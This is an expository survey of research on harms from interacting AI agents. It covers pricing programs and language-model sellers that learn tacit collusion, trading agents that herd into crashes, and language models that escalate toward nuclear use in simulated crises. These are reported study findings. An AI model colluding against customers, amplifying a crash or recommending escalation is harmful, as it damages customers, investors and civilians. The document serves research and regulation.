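Suppose that both firms have been charging 1.92 and the program tries 1.66, for which the entry is 650. It earns 41 that period, more than it would have earned by holding its price. But the rival tends to retaliate after a cut, so the best entry in the new situation is only 620. The updated entry is 0.85 × 650 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 620), or 647, which is lower than before even though the cut raised that period's earnings. After many such updates, the table reflects the cost of a price war, although nobody wrote anything about price wars into the program.

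The programs started by choosing prices at random and gradually relied more on their tables. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs for each setting until the programs' choices stopped changing. They scored profits on a scale from 0% for the competitive outcome to 100% for the joint-profit outcome, and the pairs reached between 70% and 90%. In the setting they studied most closely, two sellers reached 85%, three reached 64% and four reached 56%.

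To find out what held the prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period and watched the other. Both had been charging 1.78. The other program cut its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both then returned to the old price, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically reduced the future profits of the program that made it by 3–4%. No pair learned the grim trigger, which punishes a single price cut forever. Because the programs sometimes try random prices, that strategy would soon have set off a permanent price war by accident, just as a false alarm would end cooperation between states that used it.

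Critics argue that some results of this kind are failures to learn, since a program may keep its price high because it has not learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues raise this doubt about an earlier experiment by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak. In that experiment, programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits restricted their output even more than programs that did consider the future. A program without memory cannot punish a rival for undercutting, so its high prices must have another cause.

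One such cause is software that ignores rivals' prices. If two sellers raise their prices at the same time, each loses few customers and may wrongly conclude that customers hardly care about price. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) proves that when all sellers make this mistake and experiment too little, prices can settle almost anywhere between competitive and collusive levels. If they keep experimenting at a steady rate, prices fall to the competitive level. A seller that takes its rivals' prices into account learns the true demand and earns more than those that don't, so firms would have good reason to replace the faulty software.

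The forced price cuts answer the critics well, and a second test supports that answer. When Calvano and colleagues reduced the discount factor to 0.35, below the threshold, profits fell from 85% of the possible gain to 16%. Programs without memory also earned little more than they would have under competition. If the high prices had come mainly from poor learning, prices should have stayed high after both changes.

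The result may still be specific to Q-learning. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven other standard learning programs in a harsher market, where the cheapest seller wins every customer. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 pairings ended at or near the competitive price. Q-learning is also slow. With mid-range settings, the Q-learning programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, or more than 2,300 years at one price a day, although prices began to rise much earlier.

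### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in signs of automated pricing, such as how often a station changed its price. Most of the changes they found happened around 2017.

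A station might adopt pricing software for reasons that also affect its profits, so simply comparing stations with and without the software could mislead. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to isolate the software's effect. When a brand introduces software across its network, each of its stations becomes more likely to use it, regardless of local conditions.

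Adopting the software raised a station's margin, the gap between its pump price and its costs, but only if it had competitors nearby. In a December 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues found that in places with just two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. In their first draft, from August 2020, they estimated the increase at about 9% for stations with competitors and 28% in two-station markets where both used the software. These percentages apply to the margin, which is a small part of the price of a litre.

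The pattern matters more than the exact size. If the software had merely been better at judging what drivers would pay, a station with no competitors should have gained too, and so should the only adopter in a pair. But Assad and colleagues inferred which stations had the software from its effects and could not see how it worked, so they could not tell whether the programs had learned to punish price cuts, as in the experiments, or reduced competition in some simpler way.

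### Language models as sellers

Slow learning was the main reason to doubt that collusion between autonomous programs would matter in practice. Language models remove that obstacle because they already have general knowledge about business and need no training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for the two firms in the standard market. In each period, an agent received its costs, up to 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was a machine, and it could not send messages.

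Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets of 300 periods with each of two instructions. Both told the agent to put long-run profit first. The first added that it should not undermine profitability, and the second added that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both instructions, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to the joint-profit maximum. When asked, agents given the first instruction confirmed that they already knew a lower price sells more, so the reminder in the second changed what agents paid attention to rather than what they knew.

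A shopkeeper could write either instruction without suspecting anything. Asking the model would not help much, since ChatGPT's reply to the researchers was that it would not lead them into collusion. Fish and colleagues report that the main results also hold with the much newer GPT-5.2.

The agents' notes give some idea of why prices stayed high. Fish and colleagues rewound the markets to an early period and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of the mark-up at the joint-profit price. Sentences recommending undercutting lowered the price by almost the same amount. So the written plans affect prices modestly, though part of the change may come from erasing the agent's other notes.

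There is less evidence that these agents punish one another. When a rival's price was 10 cents lower in one period, an agent with the first instruction charged about 1 cent less in the next, and an agent with the second charged about 0.2 cents less. Q-learning programs reacted far more strongly to the forced cuts. These language models may have kept prices high to avoid a price war in which their rivals would have cut prices only slightly.

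### When the sellers differ

Real competitors rarely run the same model with the same instructions and data. Keppo and colleagues tested how much such differences matter, using a 32-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1. They set each agent's patience by stating a discount factor in its instructions, and ran ten markets of up to 1,000 periods for each combination.

| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
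|---|---|---|
| Two patient models | 1.80 | 22% |
| A patient model and one told to care only about immediate profit | 1.62 | 10% |
| A model that sees its rival's past prices and one that does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| A patient model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller patient model | 1.78 | 21% |

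The stability condition predicts the effects of impatience and missing information, but it does not explain the poor match with Q-learning. In that pairing, the language model held its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the Q-learning program kept jumping between prices and did not respond, so the pair never settled. A difference in size between two language models did not protect customers from high prices. The larger model kept its price fairly stable and the smaller one learned to follow, although this took 458 periods on average, compared with 195 for two identical models.

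Keppo and colleagues' figures suggest that collusion may be less fragile than they conclude. They report average prices of 2.00 with three models, 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five, and compare all of these with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. But the competitive price also falls as sellers join, to 1.37 with three, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Four models therefore still charged 23% above the competitive price for their number of sellers, and five charged at least 15% above it, while three had reached the full joint-profit price. More competitors clearly helped, but with four sellers customers still paid about the same percentage above the competitive price as with two.

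A smaller set of runs with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gives another reason for caution. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average. Differences in patience lowered this to 2.00 and differences in information lowered it to 2.09, as predicted. Both prices are still above the 1.92 that a single owner would have charged, so customers can pay high prices even after collusion has weakened considerably.

Lee mixed models from different companies, using the cheapest version of each. Markets where all four sellers ran Anthropic's Claude captured 79% of the possible gain from collusion. Google's Gemini markets captured 72% and DeepSeek's captured 24%. OpenAI's captured nothing, but only because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Mixing the models did not reduce collusion on average. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than expected from the results for each model on its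 own, and markets that included Claude were less collusive than expected. Only the market with one seller of each kind was clearly more competitive than the average market of identical sellers.

In the mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest price and the others settled a few cents below it. DeepSeek, the least collusive of the three models that made money from collusion, earned the most, and Gemini earned the least. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five. This looks more like one seller keeping its price high, which lets the rest charge more, than like a group using threats to keep prices high.

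The same model can behave quite differently depending on how a company connects it to the market. Bichler and colleagues found that models kept prices high when they chose one price per period after reading a full history that included their rivals' prices, even in the market where the cheapest seller makes all the sales. The same models moved towards the competitive price when they saw only a summary of their own past profits and updated a spread of possible prices every 25 periods. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same difference between the two instructions, at a lower level of prices. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first instruction and 29% with the second.

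These experiments show that language models can keep prices high without anyone asking them to, across several companies' models and several kinds of market. They do not support a general estimate of how much higher prices would be, because the result depends on the model, a sentence in its instructions, the data it sees and the other models in the market. No one can yet check the laboratory results against real shops. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing, but such systems are too new to have produced field evidence comparable to the German study.

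### Instructions and penalties

A written instruction can raise prices, and in some experiments one has also lowered them. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, prices in most markets fell to about 1.04, which was far below the competitive price and so close to cost that the agents gave up nearly all their profit. Garra's warning to DeepSeek-V3.1 reduced high prices without eliminating them. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a written ban on collusion in a market where two sellers choose how much of each product to supply and can collude by dividing the products between them. Across 90 runs, the ban made no reliable difference.

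Penalties worked better than instructions. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a system that looked for signs of coordination in market results and imposed sanctions, and severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. Garra subtracted expected damages from the sellers' profits, which brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a seller that set prices at random lowered prices further. These measures change the profits on which the stability condition depends, whereas an instruction works only if the model obeys it and the firm includes it, which a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to do.

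### Harm from too much cooperation

Pricing algorithms give people who do not put suffering first a good reason to study AI agents in groups, though this is an odd basis for research on conflict. The algorithms also illustrate why making each agent serve its owner is not enough, since each of them was working toward its owner's goal.

Two firms that compete hard and earn 22.3 each, when both could have earned 33.7, fit the definition of conflict. Their price war is a costly failure to cooperate for them, but to their customers it is how a market should work. The definition considers only the parties to the dispute. This matters little for wars, which usually hurt bystanders too, but it matters for price competition because customers benefit from it.

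This also changes who has a reason to support the research. Two states that might stumble into a war both have some interest in finding a way to avoid it. But sellers profit when their programs collude, so the pressure for a remedy has to come from customers and competition authorities.

Research on pricing algorithms and research on AI conflict still share some of the same science. Petrol sellers and parties to an arms treaty both weigh a one-off gain from breaking an agreement against a discounted later loss, and poor monitoring affects both in the same way. A good way to test whether any group of agents cooperates because of threats is to force one to break the pattern and watch how the others respond. But a competition authority would use the findings to break up cooperation, while Clifton's agenda aims to make cooperation possible between agents that would otherwise fight. The agenda's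 methods could also help sellers collude.

The two aims conflict most clearly when agents differ from each other. In the concert game, separately trained programs failed to settle on the same outcome, which looked like a danger. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning program, the two similarly failed to settle on an outcome, and prices fell.

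## Flash crashes in automated trading

Pricing software costs customers a little at a time, but programs that trade shares can do far more damage in minutes, even when they haven't learned to cooperate and aren't in conflict. The best-known case is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, one of the few historical examples that Hammond and colleagues give. At its lowest that afternoon, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%. It then recovered most of the loss within minutes, as FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reported.

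### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon in a joint report. Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

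Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade many times a second and hold what they buy only briefly. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock exchanges. From about 2:41 the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of their contracts, and they increasingly traded with one another. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all E-mini trading, but their holdings rose by only about 200.

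This passing back and forth mattered because of the 9% rule. If 50,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program tries to sell 4,500 in the next. If fast traders double the volume by trading the same contracts among themselves, the program tries to sell 9,000, even though there are no new buyers.

By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen more than 5% in under five minutes. The remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, though traders could still place or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

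The mutual fund company's program kept selling until 2:51. It sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and more than that afterward, while prices were recovering. A large sale therefore cannot explain the crash by itself, since the damage also depended on how many buyers were available.

Some shares fell much further than the index. Many small investors had placed stop-loss orders, which sell a share automatically once its price falls to a chosen level, and these orders reached a market with hardly any buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades, but an investor who had sold at half price had to accept the loss. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop.

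### How much the fast traders contributed

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade during market hours on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They picked out the 16 most active intermediaries from more than 15,000 accounts and called them high-frequency traders. These accounts traded constantly but held small positions. The relationship between their trading and the price did not change when the market fell.

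The fast traders could not have absorbed the sale either. They never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days, and they and slower intermediaries together never held more than 6,000. In the minutes before the crash, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors bought.

In an earlier draft, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) were more critical, concluding that fast traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The two conclusions are compatible. Even on ordinary days, fast traders tended to buy in the seconds when the price was rising and sell when it was falling, while slower intermediaries did the opposite. This pattern may do little harm in a calm market but still deepen a fall when buyers are scarce. The fast traders' sale of 2,000 contracts coincided with a further sharp drop, though the timing alone does not prove that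 the sale caused it.

The seller's role is disputed too. CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only about 1% of the 5.7 million traded that day. But that total included contracts that fast traders had passed around repeatedly, which made the seller's share look smaller. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the selling program always waited for buyers to accept its price, but the economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which accept whatever price is available. CFTC commissioner Chilton concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". The evidence fits that view best, because a careless selling rule, nervous buyers and fast traders with little capacity each made the others more dangerous.

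### How selling feeds on itself

Individually harmless programs can produce a crash together. Suppose a share costs $100, and ten programs each respond to every $1 drop by selling enough to lower the price another 5 cents. Together, they add 50 cents to each $1 drop. If an outside investor's sale lowers the price by $2, the programs' first response lowers it another $1, their response to that drop lowers it another 50 cents, and so on, until the total fall approaches $4.

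If r is the further fall that follows each $1 drop, the total is the first fall divided by (1 − r). The total rises slowly as programs join, and then very fast:

| Number of programs | Further fall per $1 drop (r) | Total fall after a $2 shock |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $2 |
| 10 | $0.50 | $4 |
| 15 | $0.75 | $8 |
| 18 | $0.90 | $20 |
| 20 | $1.00 | No limit until buyers return or the programs run out of shares |

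A shortage of buyers has the same effect as extra programs. If each sale moves the price by 9 cents instead of 5, ten programs are enough to turn the $2 shock into a $20 fall. A developer who tested one program alone would see it move the price by a few cents and find nothing wrong. The example also suggests that a five-second pause helped so much in 2010 because it interrupted the chain of responses and gave buyers time to return.

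Some of the largest losses in automated trading have causes other than such loops. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of a mistake in its own software. Its technicians had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, incoming orders activated a disused function that kept buying and selling without registering that it had already filled the orders. The firm made more than four million unwanted trades.

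A proper test of the eighth server would have exposed Knight's error, whatever other traders' programs were doing. The selling program in 2010 worked as its owner had set it to, and might have attracted little notice if there had been plenty of buyers. The two cases overlap somewhat, because the program's owner had also made a mistake by choosing a poor rule. But only the 2010 crash gives a reason to study groups of programs as well as single ones.

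### AI traders that act alike

The programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. A trader built on a language model can read the news and weigh a decision, which might make it less likely to sell just because the price has fallen. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models took part in a trading experiment that usually produces bubbles and crashes with human traders. Most of the models kept prices close to the asset's true value. Their results were also more alike than people's, which could be a weakness because, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), naive traders can produce sensible prices only if they make different mistakes.

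There is some evidence that AI traders make the same mistakes as each other. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. In another study, by Ross and colleagues, AI traders that read the same misleading commentary all mispriced an asset together, and more capable models behaved more alike.

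Wang and Saxena then measured how such similarity could affect a crash. They gave three recent models 108 descriptions of a market, three times each, and asked whether to buy, sell or hold. Every description included a holding of 300 shares. When there was no news, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna never traded. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases where the price had just dropped 6% and the holding was already losing money. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes sold and sometimes bought after a fall.

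Wang and Saxena then simulated an hour of trading in a share worth $100. Each agent acted every four minutes, with the probabilities measured for its model, while other traders bought whenever the price was below $100. They tried one large sale that the market could absorb and another that caused a crash about as deep as the one in 2010. The table gives the deepest fall in price, averaged over 50 runs.

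| 400 agents acting like | After the smaller sale | After the larger sale |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7% | 17.3% |

With 800 DeepSeek agents, the larger fall reached 23.7%. With 400 agents that made faster decisions, acting every minute, it reached 35.9%. An ordinary stop-loss order was more dangerous in the simulation than a language model's judgement. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents a stop-loss order at a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, because each automatic sale triggered others. When they made agents stop trading at the same 3% loss instead of selling, the agents no longer deepened the crash at all.

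Using models from several companies would help against this loop, since one of the three models ignored price changes. It would help less when the agents read the same news. DeepSeek and Gemini always sold after reading an unsourced report that the traded company was under investigation, and GPT-5.6-luna sold in 77% of cases. True news also made the price fall too far. When the share's real value dropped by 8%, 400 agents of any of the three kinds pushed the price roughly another 10% below the new value.

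The simulated market was small. The 400 agents together held shares worth about $12 million, and the market was about as deep as one for a thinly traded stock, so the same number of agents would hardly move a large company's share price. The DeepSeek result is fairly robust to chance variation in the model's answers, but it comes from one model with one prompt. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey published in May, calls crashes caused by AI agents plausible but finds no studies of their effect on markets at scale.

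How soon such crashes could matter depends on how much trading AI agents do. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Small investors may be moving faster, since the American broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts traded by AI agents by September.

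The Bank of England's warnings have grown more pointed. Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that in October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time. In November 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers. The committee's assessment that month examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These warnings concern possible damage rather than damage already recorded. The Bank is also working with the German central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to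 find out which features of AI agents make them herd.

### Traders that learn to hold back

Trading programs can also harm a market by cooperating. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes simulations by Dou and colleagues in which trading programs have some information about an asset's true value and learn by trial and error. If one program buys heavily, the price jumps and reveals its information, so each can keep buying cheaply for longer if they all buy cautiously. The programs learned to do this without communicating, and earned more than they would have under competition. This hurt other investors, because prices carried less information and trading became harder.

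Dou and colleagues found two routes to this result, which resemble the rival explanations for why pricing programs set high prices. In some markets, the traders punished any program that traded too aggressively. In others, they had all mistakenly learned to trade too cautiously, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Punishment worked only when prices did not reflect information too well and the informed traders' advantage was not too large. Shared mistakes persisted even in efficient markets, so a regulator who looked only for threats of punishment would miss some of the harm.

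### Instability without a dispute

In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the agents' haste hurt the investors, who ended up 6.9% worse off in the deeper crash with 400 DeepSeek agents than if they had kept their shares. This fits the definition of conflict, because the investors would have been better off if every agent had held on. But the agents made no demands or threats, and none was told that the others existed, so Clifton's research on bargaining and credible commitment is of little use here. A broker or exchange can impose a remedy without the agents' consent. In the simulation, a rule that froze orders after a sudden fall removed the agents' effect on both large sales.

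A financial regulator has good reason to fund research on how many similar agents a market can handle and when to stop them, but the reason is weaker than the headline losses suggest. Wang and Saxena note that the 2010 crash erased nearly a trillion dollars in market value. The loss was brief, however, and investors who bought near the bottom gained much of what the sellers lost.

In a speech summarised by Regulation Tomorrow (2024), Hall suggested that trading programs might learn to profit by deliberately amplifying a shock. This would bring trading closer to Clifton's concerns, because such a program would exploit other traders instead of merely reacting as they do, though it would still not need to bargain with them.

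The quick recovery in 2010 also depended on conditions that other settings may lack. An exchange could stop all trading at once, and the companies themselves were worth about as much at 3:08 as at 2:32. Neither condition would hold in a "flash war", in which automated military systems escalate a clash faster than people can intervene.

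## Escalation when AI systems advise or act in military crises

A flash war would be the military counterpart of a flash crash. Suppose two hostile states let software direct their border defences, and each program answers any attack with 20% more force than it received, to deter the next one. A drone strays across the border, one side shoots it down, and the other fires at the battery responsible. If each exchange takes 20 seconds and officers need five minutes to understand the situation and order a halt, there will be 15 exchanges before the order, and the force used will have grown about 15-fold. If each program had answered with 20% less force, the clash would have shrunk to under 4% of its original size in the same time. Speed is therefore dangerous when the rule is bad, because nobody has time to notice the problem.

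Neither side can switch off the other's weapons, and whichever pauses first risks being hit. States may also have a reason to give up the option of pausing. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), a scholar of strategy at King's College London, cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automation can make a nuclear threat more credible because it reduces human control. Payne also notes that the military analyst Paul Scharre warned early on that algorithms could act faster than humans can deliberate.

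No known war has begun this way. AI could also worsen a crisis that people still control. A model advising a government might recommend harsher action than a human expert would. If a weapon fires by mistake, the other side might think it was deliberate.

### What armed forces already use

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how little time people may have to check a machine's work. American forces used the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that helps select targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they and their allies struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to confirm that a target is legitimate, so mistakes will follow.

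One strike on the first day hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Media reports blamed outdated intelligence, overreliance on AI and ignored warnings, but the Pentagon has not published its findings. The case supports the worry about hurried review, but it is not an example of a flash war, because a president ordered the attack and people planned the campaign.

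Maven's record is also weak evidence about language models in particular. Most of their known military use is office work. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for language models, had 1.7 million users by the end of August 2026, when it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, 2026). The new versions handle unclassified material, and much of the work they could help with is in personnel, logistics and contracting.

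Other uses are closer to combat. The US War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, whose AI will run on classified networks. Officials said the tools would combine data, improve situational awareness and support decisions by people in combat, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The deals followed a contract dispute with Anthropic over ethical limits on AI in warfare and surveillance (DefenseScoop, 2026). How the department would use the tools was still unclear when it announced the agreements in May, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

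In June, a senior Pentagon official said that American forces had used Grok in the strikes on Iran, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026), a Turkish news report. We can't tell from this claim alone whether Grok summarised intelligence or chose targets, which carry very different risks. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* describes a disclosure by Anthropic that an Iran-linked group had also used a commercial model, Claude, to try to target American naval forces. Neither report describes a language model advising a government on whether to escalate a crisis, so the evidence on that question comes from simulations.

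### Do models recommend harsher action than experts?

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight fictional countries interacting over 14 days. Later studies build on this simulation, but it is now mainly of historical interest because its models are several generations old. In each run, a single model played all eight countries. The study compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each day, every country could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack.

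Rivera and colleagues ran each model ten times from each of three starting points: peace, an invasion and a cyberattack. Every model built up its armed forces, and none de-escalated significantly over the 14 days. In the runs that started from peace, GPT-4 and Claude 2 took no nuclear actions, while such actions made up about 0.2% of those taken by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat and 7% of those taken by GPT-4-Base. GPT-4-Base lacked the later training given to the other models, which suggests that this training does much to restrain them.

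The study's main measure, an escalation score, can mislead because it adds up actions, so a country that takes many non-violent actions can outscore one that takes a few violent ones. Posturing adds 4 points, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear action 60, while each step towards peace subtracts 2. In the scenario with a peaceful start, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 with no violent actions, while Llama-2-Chat averaged 4.4 and occasionally took nuclear action. The rates of violent and nuclear actions are more informative than the score.

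No people played that game, so it could not show whether human experts would have done better. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts, divided into 48 teams, with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the same crisis. Each team advised the American president as small Chinese militia vessels surrounded a carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. In the second of two moves, a new AI-enabled American weapon misfired and caused casualties among the militia.

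GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. Only some of the differences were towards escalation. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. The second move showed no clear pattern. Payne says the study found models significantly more aggressive than people, but Lamparth and colleagues conclude only that models can be.

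The human experts were often aggressive too. Human teams that tried to calm the crisis in the first move turned aggressive in the second 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The human figure is uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction, so the gap with GPT-4 may be due to chance.

How the models reacted to their instructions is a stronger reason for caution. GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels when the briefing listed the president's priorities, which were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Describing the whole team as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to any model. The models also became more aggressive when they wrote out a discussion among the advisers before answering. An official who included or skipped this discussion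 for convenience could change the advice without realising it.

### Nuclear crises with a deadline

Payne's simulation, published in February 2026, used newer models and let each crisis build over many turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

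In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the threshold for using nuclear weapons on the battlefield. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. The table shows the share of each model's games in which it reached or exceeded a given level.

| Model | Battlefield nuclear use | Threat to destroy cities | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
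| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The first column may slightly overstate actual use, because the scale ranks a threat against cities above a battlefield strike. A model could therefore pass the threshold with a threat alone, and three times a model made such a threat before either side had used a weapon. In the last column, Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 never did, but it twice chose a slightly lower level and a random accident built into the game pushed it to the top.

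Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, at which the side holding more territory would win, although in eleven of them one side won outright by building an overwhelming lead. GPT-5.2 crossed the battlefield threshold in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight of its games with one. It lost all four games without a deadline against other models and won six of its eight games with one. A safety test without a deadline would have made it look like the most restrained of the three models.

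These results depend heavily on the rules. Each turn, the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Fighting wore down both armies, but simulated leaders, unlike real ones, have no family in the capital and do not have to live in the country afterwards. Payne calls it remarkable that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer, but the rules make this less surprising, because the side that conceded lost ground.

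The wording of the scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, they read that all options had to be considered when the alternative was the nation's destruction. Both scenarios appeared only in games with deadlines, so the apparent effect of a deadline includes the effect of a more frightening story. Payne concedes that the design cannot fully separate the two effects, but argues that each model behaved too consistently across scenarios for the stories to explain everything.

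Some evidence supports that reply. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played the scenario about keeping allies' trust, neither did more than hint at nuclear weapons in all 40 turns. In another open-ended scenario, a game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended by the seventh. The rules allowed restraint but penalized it when the opponent was less restrained. A defence ministry that chose its adviser by counting victories in games like these would tend to reject the more cautious model.

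### The same question asked five times

The *Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) uses single multiple-choice questions instead of the long game. The team came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and Scale AI, a company that develops AI for the US government. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the wording and the country receiving the advice, then put each resulting question to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

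In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

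This seems to contradict Payne's finding, especially as both studies tested GPT-5.2. Part of the difference arises because rare choices add up over many decisions. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 32 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being nuclear use, the chance of at least one nuclear use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. The remaining difference probably comes from the rules, the scenarios and facing an opponent that also escalates.

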